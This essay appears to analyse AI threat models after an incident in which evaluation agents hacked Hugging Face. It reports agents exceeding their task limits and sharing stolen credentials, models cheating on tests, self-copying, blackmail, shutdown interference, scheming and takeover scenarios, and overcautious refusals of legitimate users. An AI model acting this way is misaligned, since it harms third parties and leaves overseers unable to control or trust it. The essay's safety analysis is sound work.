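Training can also leave a habit that serves no purpose. Alexander gives the example of GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 in about 5% of unrelated conversations, apparently because training had rewarded calculator use. The agents in the ExploitGym runs may have begun probing their surroundings for a similar reason. But a habit of probing would not explain why they turned down flags they had already worked out, or why they organised research into a scorer that none of them had seen.

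After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack outside systems during ExploitGym. In early results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the harness and instructions OpenAI uses in its products, which tell it to stay within bounds. This supports Christiano's point that people can change what an AI pursues by changing its prompt. But when agents share what they find, even a very low rate could be enough to start an attack. In the incident, a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into its servers, and hundreds of others then used them.

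OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the message board, and those allowed more reasoning were more likely to use it. But less dramatic cheating is common. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, cites figures from the UK government's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%. In at least half of its attempts, Sol had noticed the rule it was breaking. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discusses other incidents from the same summer in which AI models took unauthorised action against real systems.

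### Staged tests of self-preservation

Earlier evidence that AI might act against people's wishes came largely from tests researchers staged, and some of it was weaker than it first appeared. One example is Harari's story about GPT-4 and the hired worker. According to Gefter's essay in Quanta Magazine, the transcripts show that the researchers told the model to hire someone on the website TaskRabbit and gave it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They also dealt with the worker on its behalf and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. GPT-4 did make up an excuse about poor eyesight when the worker grew suspicious, so the test is evidence that it could produce a useful lie, but the researchers supplied the goal and most of the plan.

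Gefter makes a similar objection to a test by Apollo Research, in which a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. The researchers had told it to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and said that "nothing else matters". They then let it read an email saying the company was replacing it because the company no longer wanted that goal, along with information about how it might copy itself. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton defended the argument that survival is a means to other goals, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that people don't reason this way when someone asks them for a cup of coffee. The test gives Hinton's argument limited support, since a model with one overriding goal did treat its own survival as a means. It doesn't show how often this would happen with an ordinary task, where other things do matter.

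In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in a simulated office. Some of them blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced, and explicit instructions against such behaviour made the blackmail less common but did not stop it. In another test that year, by Palisade Research, models working through maths problems interfered with a program that was about to shut them down. Researchers at Google DeepMind traced this result largely to ambiguous instructions. The models were told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. When the researchers specified that the shutdown did, the models allowed it.

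Ambiguity explains much less of the Hugging Face incident, because the agents wrote down the limits of their task before exceeding them. No one had suggested Hugging Face as a target or shown them how to attack it. The incident is consistent with Gefter's view, published three months earlier, that AI shows no sign of a will to live. It also supports Mitchell's warning in the same essay that AI with access to real systems could do catastrophic damage even if it were only playing a role.

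If anything, the agents' behaviour is evidence against a survival instinct. Several agreed to experiments that would end their runs, and the agent that started the message board passed its work to a successor instead of trying to keep going. Bostrom's argument can accommodate this, because if survival is only a means to a goal, an agent that expects to fail at its task has little reason to keep running, and an agent whose successor can continue the work has even less.

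## What follows for the main threat models

The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued an aim well enough to break into another company, but there is little sign that the aim would have lasted beyond the test. How reassuring this is depends on the threat model, the step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Some require an AI that hides one objective for years, while others don't require it to have goals.

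### A patient schemer

The most demanding threat model is an AI that behaves well under supervision and acts on a hidden objective once it expects to succeed. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith says such an AI would need more than the planning and strategic awareness in his earlier argument. It would also have to stick to a plan long enough to complete it, care about results far enough ahead for gaining power to be useful, and judge going rogue to be better overall than its best alternative.

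Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the conditions about planning and motives, but he is less sure how far ahead they care. Developers could produce long-term concern by accident. For example, a model trained to be harmless might come to care about minimising harm even in the distant future.

Long-term scheming is also difficult for language agents because each session normally starts from its own prompt. If people control what passes between sessions, a scheming agent that waits a year to act needs its objective in the model's weights, and every copy has to decide separately to keep waiting. One copy that acts early could expose the plan. In the experiments and incidents so far, aims that outlasted a session or a change of model mostly persisted through written records. Models' stated preferences did not reliably affect how hard they worked.

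Current language agents therefore probably don't fit this threat model. The evidence is weak, though, because few of the tests included the most capable models and a skilled schemer would pass most of them. Finding an agent that favoured the same outcome across unrelated jobs, when nobody had assigned it that outcome, would change this conclusion. The conclusion would also need reconsidering if agents' weights kept changing over months of work, since an aim could then develop without appearing in any file.

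### Agents that share a narrow aim

An AI takeover might not require a scheming AI. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes her account of how the rest of a takeover might happen. As companies hand more work to agents, a rogue group of them could gain control of an AI company and the systems it develops next. If governments and armies depended on those systems by then, the agents could seize power by force.

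Most of what the main threat models describe requires only that agents pursue a single task and cooperate to some degree, and current agents can do both. But they don't control anything large enough to make these scenarios possible, and they usually have no reason to keep power once the task ends. A task without a natural end, such as making a company grow, could give them that reason.

A short-lived aim might also keep coming back. Yudkowsky and colleagues repeat Dwarkesh Patel's account, in which several secret AI "civilizations" formed over the summer of 2026, each starting afresh after the last had gone. If that is accurate, training had probably made the models prone to this behaviour, so deleting the agents' messages would not have removed the cause.

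Steckler doubts the final step, because he thinks seizing military power is much harder than these stories suggest. The difficulty matters because, as Carlsmith explains, an AI that could take over very easily, by many routes, would do so even if it only slightly preferred the result. An AI without that advantage has to consider the risk of failure, what it would have to do along the way, and what it could get by cooperating, so taking over a country would rarely be the best way to achieve a goal such as passing a test.

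This threat model therefore becomes more plausible as AI grows more capable and people give it more control. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year if nothing slows development. The forecast is about capability, and whether such an AI would try to overthrow the government depends on its aims.

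### Misguided power-seeking

Both of these threat models assume that AI reaches for power when it has a plausible chance of getting it. A simplified version of Carlsmith's framework shows what this implies. Going rogue is worthwhile for an AI if

*p*S + (1 − *p*)F > N

where *p* is its chance of success, S and F are the values it places on success and failure, and N is the value of its best alternative. If S is 100, F is −20 and N is 10, it should act only if *p* is above 25%. An AI with a 1% chance would do better to wait until it was more capable or people depended on it more. This is why the classic scenario puts the danger late.

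Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that the danger could come earlier:

1. Training can give a model a tendency to seek power that doesn't depend on power being useful for something else. The tendency might come from a character the model has learned to simulate, or from reinforcement learning.
2. AI's abilities are uneven. A model may be excellent at self-contained tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether an action would advance a broader plan.
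3. Such a model could successfully carry out dangerous steps in a plan that has no plausible chance of success.
4. It could do so as soon as it had the skills for those steps, which may be long before any AI could actually take over.

In the example above, an AI with a 1% chance of success would go ahead if it wrongly estimated that chance at 40%. An AI that valued gaining access for its own sake might not make the comparison at all. If an agent shut down a region's electricity as the first step in a hopeless plan to control the government, hospitals would lose power even though the plan failed.

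The weakest premise is that models seek power for its own sake. Some of the Hugging Face agents collected credentials they had no immediate use for, but the main coordinating agent seems to have stopped seeking access once it no longer looked useful. The behaviour seen so far mostly concerns access to computers, and habitually collecting passwords is very different from wanting to rule.

Taylor's second premise has better support. The Hugging Face agents were skilled enough to break into a company but lacked the judgement to see that they didn't need to. So AI agents can already be dangerous when they pursue an ordinary task in a misguided way, even if it remains speculative that they would pursue power like this.

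A plan that cannot succeed cannot permanently disempower humanity, unless it does so much damage that people never recover. Taylor's argument therefore supports Carlsmith's premise about enormous damage more than his premise about permanent loss of control. The danger from such plans could also be short-lived, because METR has found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Better judgement would prevent hopeless attempts, but it would also help an AI recognise a plan that could work.

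### Accidents and misuse

An AI can cause an accident without having bad aims. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, argues that people always leave part of a goal unstated. Someone fetching you a coffee knows without being told not to buy a coffee plantation. A robot vacuum cleaner that a researcher tried to teach not to bump into things learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back.

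Schneier's more worrying example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. An AI told to maximise performance and pass the tests might find the same trick without any concept of cheating. Its developers would see good results and might never discover how it achieved them. Schneier therefore thinks exploiting a system's rules accidentally is worse than doing so deliberately.

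Current agents can already cause such accidents, but a catastrophe would probably require many failures at once. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting a customer's records in each session, and a company runs 1 million sessions a day. About 100 customers would lose their records daily, which is serious, but backups could largely repair the damage. If every copy of the agent had the same hidden fault, and one date or message triggered it, all the customers could lose their records at the same time. Erratic errors are therefore less likely than consistent ones to add up to a catastrophe, and the danger grows as more critical systems rely on one model.

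In misuse, a person supplies the lasting aim and the strategy. The AI only has to pursue the task it is given, or merely answer questions about how to build a weapon. Schneier gives the example of someone who feeds an AI the world's tax codes and tells it to find profitable loopholes. The AI's lack of its own goals offers no protection, and greater obedience makes the problem worse. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, Anthropic found by March 2026 that its Mythos model could hack about as well as a nation state. Whether someone can misuse such a model depends on who has access to it and how well its safeguards work.

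### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental progress in AI could wear away people's influence over the systems that run society, until the loss amounted to an existential catastrophe. They think current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this.

Governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Each employer can save money by replacing staff with AI, but together employers that do so weaken one of the main reasons for institutions to serve people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how AI could displace people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. It classes this as an unintentional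 risk that involves many actors, with no single agent or event to blame.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The objection is reasonable, since mass unemployment could lead to unrest or leave companies with too few customers to pay for more AI. But governments and other companies are customers too, and a state competing with its rivals might keep investing through a social crisis.

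AI could disempower people by taking over their work without wanting anything, but it would have to be able to do that work. If language agents stayed unreliable at long tasks, employers would keep people to supervise and correct them, and disempowerment would probably be slower and less complete. A lack of goal-directed agency would therefore reduce even this risk, though only because it would make AI less useful.

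| Threat model | Agency it needs | Whether current language agents have it | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient schemer | Stable aims across tasks, and patience | Probably not, though the evidence is weak | Agents that favour the same unassigned outcome in unrelated jobs |
| Agents that share a narrow aim | Pursuit of one task, and cooperation | Yes, but they lack the power to take over | Control of AI companies or armies; tasks with no end |
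| Misguided power-seeking | Pursuit of power, with poor judgement about plans | The poor judgement, but not clearly the pursuit of power | Agents that seek power when it doesn't help their task |
| Accidents | None | They already cause accidents | More critical systems that rely on one model |
| Misuse | None, or pursuit of one task | Yes | Wider access to capable models, or weaker safeguards |
| Gradual disempowerment | No aims, but enough skill to replace people | For some work | Reliable performance of long tasks |

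### How the remedies differ

Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do and what it gains by behaving well. Societies use both to prevent crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by locking doors.

Motivation control matters most for coherent agents, since such an agent will pursue its one aim wherever its options allow. Developers have to specify the right goal and find out whether the agent has a different one. The approach in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) starts by making an AI follow instructions in situations where it couldn't successfully go rogue, so researchers can correct mistakes without much harm. The difficulty is making the good behaviour carry over to situations where going rogue could succeed, because a mistake then could be disastrous.

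Option control can work without anyone knowing the agent's aims. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) considers it most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent. More advanced AI might use strategies that people could neither anticipate nor detect. Checking every action could also cost too much, or take so long that a warning would come after the damage.

One form of option control makes cooperation more attractive. In the earlier example, raising N from 10 to 40 would raise the chance of success the AI needs from 25% to 50%. Carlsmith is more hopeful about rewards for AI with short-term or easily satisfied aims than for AI that always wants more resources. An agent that only wants to pass a test might accept full marks for honestly reporting that its task is impossible, if it believed the offer.

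Rewards and threats are of little use with an agent that doesn't weigh them properly. If it misjudges its chance of success or makes a slip, developers need to stop the action itself. They can give it access only to the files and servers its job requires, state where the task ends, and require approval before it does anything irreversible. Reliability testing also helps because it can reveal frequent mistakes, but it is unlikely to reveal a hidden aim. Taylor similarly concludes that misguided power-seeking calls for more attention to option control, which might also help people prepare for AI that seeks power rationally.

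These remedies can conflict. Training that makes an agent more reliable may also make it better at pursuing the wrong goal. simeon_c (2026) argues in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* that safeguards against misuse can cause misalignment. A model that must resist determined manipulation may become so suspicious of anything near a forbidden subject that it disobeys legitimate users. He bases this mainly on one incident involving his co-founder, which is better evidence that the conflict is possible than that it is common.

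Neither kind of control over a single AI would do much about gradual disempowerment, since every system could be working as its owner intended. Kulveit and colleagues call for regulation, international coordination and ways to strengthen people's influence.

### Whether planning for coherent agents misdirects effort

Sceptics can make a good case that AI safety researchers devote too much effort to schemers. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) places instrumental convergence among sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, most of which turned out badly. He also thinks relying on it too heavily could encourage warlike and nationalistic attitudes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a narrower criticism in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He takes the risks of AI seriously but thinks people who consider catastrophe inevitable have mistaken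 a vague argument about incentives for proof.

Slapdash security and testing could also explain the incidents of 2026, and Sam notes that some people hold this view. If they are right, ordinary engineering would have prevented much of the harm. Steckler adds that poorly controlled AI, especially in the military, is dangerous now, and that many of the remedies would also reduce the risk of takeover. He expects officials to take these dangers more seriously than stories about AI overthrowing governments.

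The main reply is that commercial pressure is changing the agents. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses Drexler's proposal that advanced AI could consist of separate services with no overall agency, but adds that there may be pressure to build agents anyway. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* predicts that people will build AI with long-term goals, and notes that companies already offer tools that plan and carry out research. Customers who now delegate a day's programming may later want an agent to manage their retirement savings for decades.

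This reply supports preparing for agents with aims that last months or years, but not for an agent that pursues a single objective forever. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI that cares about an unlimited future, and he expects many useful tasks to be too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. Relying on the sceptics' position still becomes riskier as tasks get longer, because agents will have more time to benefit from extra power and people will check their work less often.

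Steckler is right that the remedies overlap, since tight permissions can limit both an erratic agent and a schemer. But finding a hidden aim is a separate problem, because a schemer could respect every boundary until it no longer needed to. Methods for finding such aims take time to develop, and Christiano told Patel in their interview that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If researchers waited for clear evidence of a schemer before starting that work, they might find one before they had any reliable way to deal with it.
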